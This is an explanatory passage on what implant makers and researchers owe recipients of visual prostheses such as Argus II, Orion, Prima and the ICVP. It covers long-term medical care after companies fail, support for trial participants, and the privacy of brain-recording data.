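More than 350 people received an Argus II, which the FDA approved in 2013 (Koff, 2026, *Vendors Report Progress with Cortical Visual Prosthetics*). Its maker, Second Sight, discontinued it in 2019 because of financial difficulties. Zhou and colleagues write that this raised concerns about long-term support and the treatment of late complications. These can include erosion of the tissue covering the eye, retinal detachment and device failure, so users may need specialist care long after a company stops selling the implant.

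Orion's future is uncertain too. Surgeons removed the implants from three of its six users after their three-year visits and from a fourth at the end of the study, apparently leaving two people with implants. Second Sight merged into Vivani Medical in 2022, and its implant business became a subsidiary called Cortigent. Koff (2026), in *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*, reports that Cortigent agreed in August 2026 to join ClearOne, a former maker of conferencing equipment that had sold its main business. Auditors had expressed substantial doubt that either company could continue operating.

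The merger is meant to raise $10 million to $15 million. Koff doubts this will pay for the planned trial of about 60 people, let alone for bringing Orion to market. A new owner can also rescue a product. Prima's original developer, Pixium Vision, struggled financially before Science Corporation took over the implant and brought it to the European market.

Participants in Elche, by contrast, know before the operation that the array will come out after six months and that they should expect no benefit. The researchers don't owe them a permanent prosthesis. But participants accept two operations mainly to benefit others, which gives them a strong claim to medical care for any later effects, psychological support if they miss the phosphenes, and an explanation of what the study found.

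The ICVP is permanent, so its recipients depend on the team for much longer than recipients of a temporary implant. Without the external coil and software, the electrodes would stay in the brain but produce no vision. Before the first operation, a sponsor could set aside money for repairs, medical care and, if the recipient wants it, removal. It could also agree to release the technical specifications if it stops supporting the device.

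Lifetime support might cost too much for small research groups to run trials. This is a good reason to limit the promised support, for example to a fixed period of repairs, but a weaker reason to make participants pay for treating complications. Companies that sell an implant as a treatment should probably promise more than researchers running an experiment, because customers will plan their lives around the implant.

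A prosthesis based on the *Neuron* study's method would also depend on updates to its model as the electrodes and the brain changed, so it could become less accurate after a company closed even if the hardware still worked. Giving users a copy of their model and calibration data would make it easier for another team to take over. These data also need protection, because activity in V1 may reflect what a person remembers or imagines as well as what the implant makes them see. Zhou and colleagues list the privacy of brain recordings among the field's main ethical concerns.
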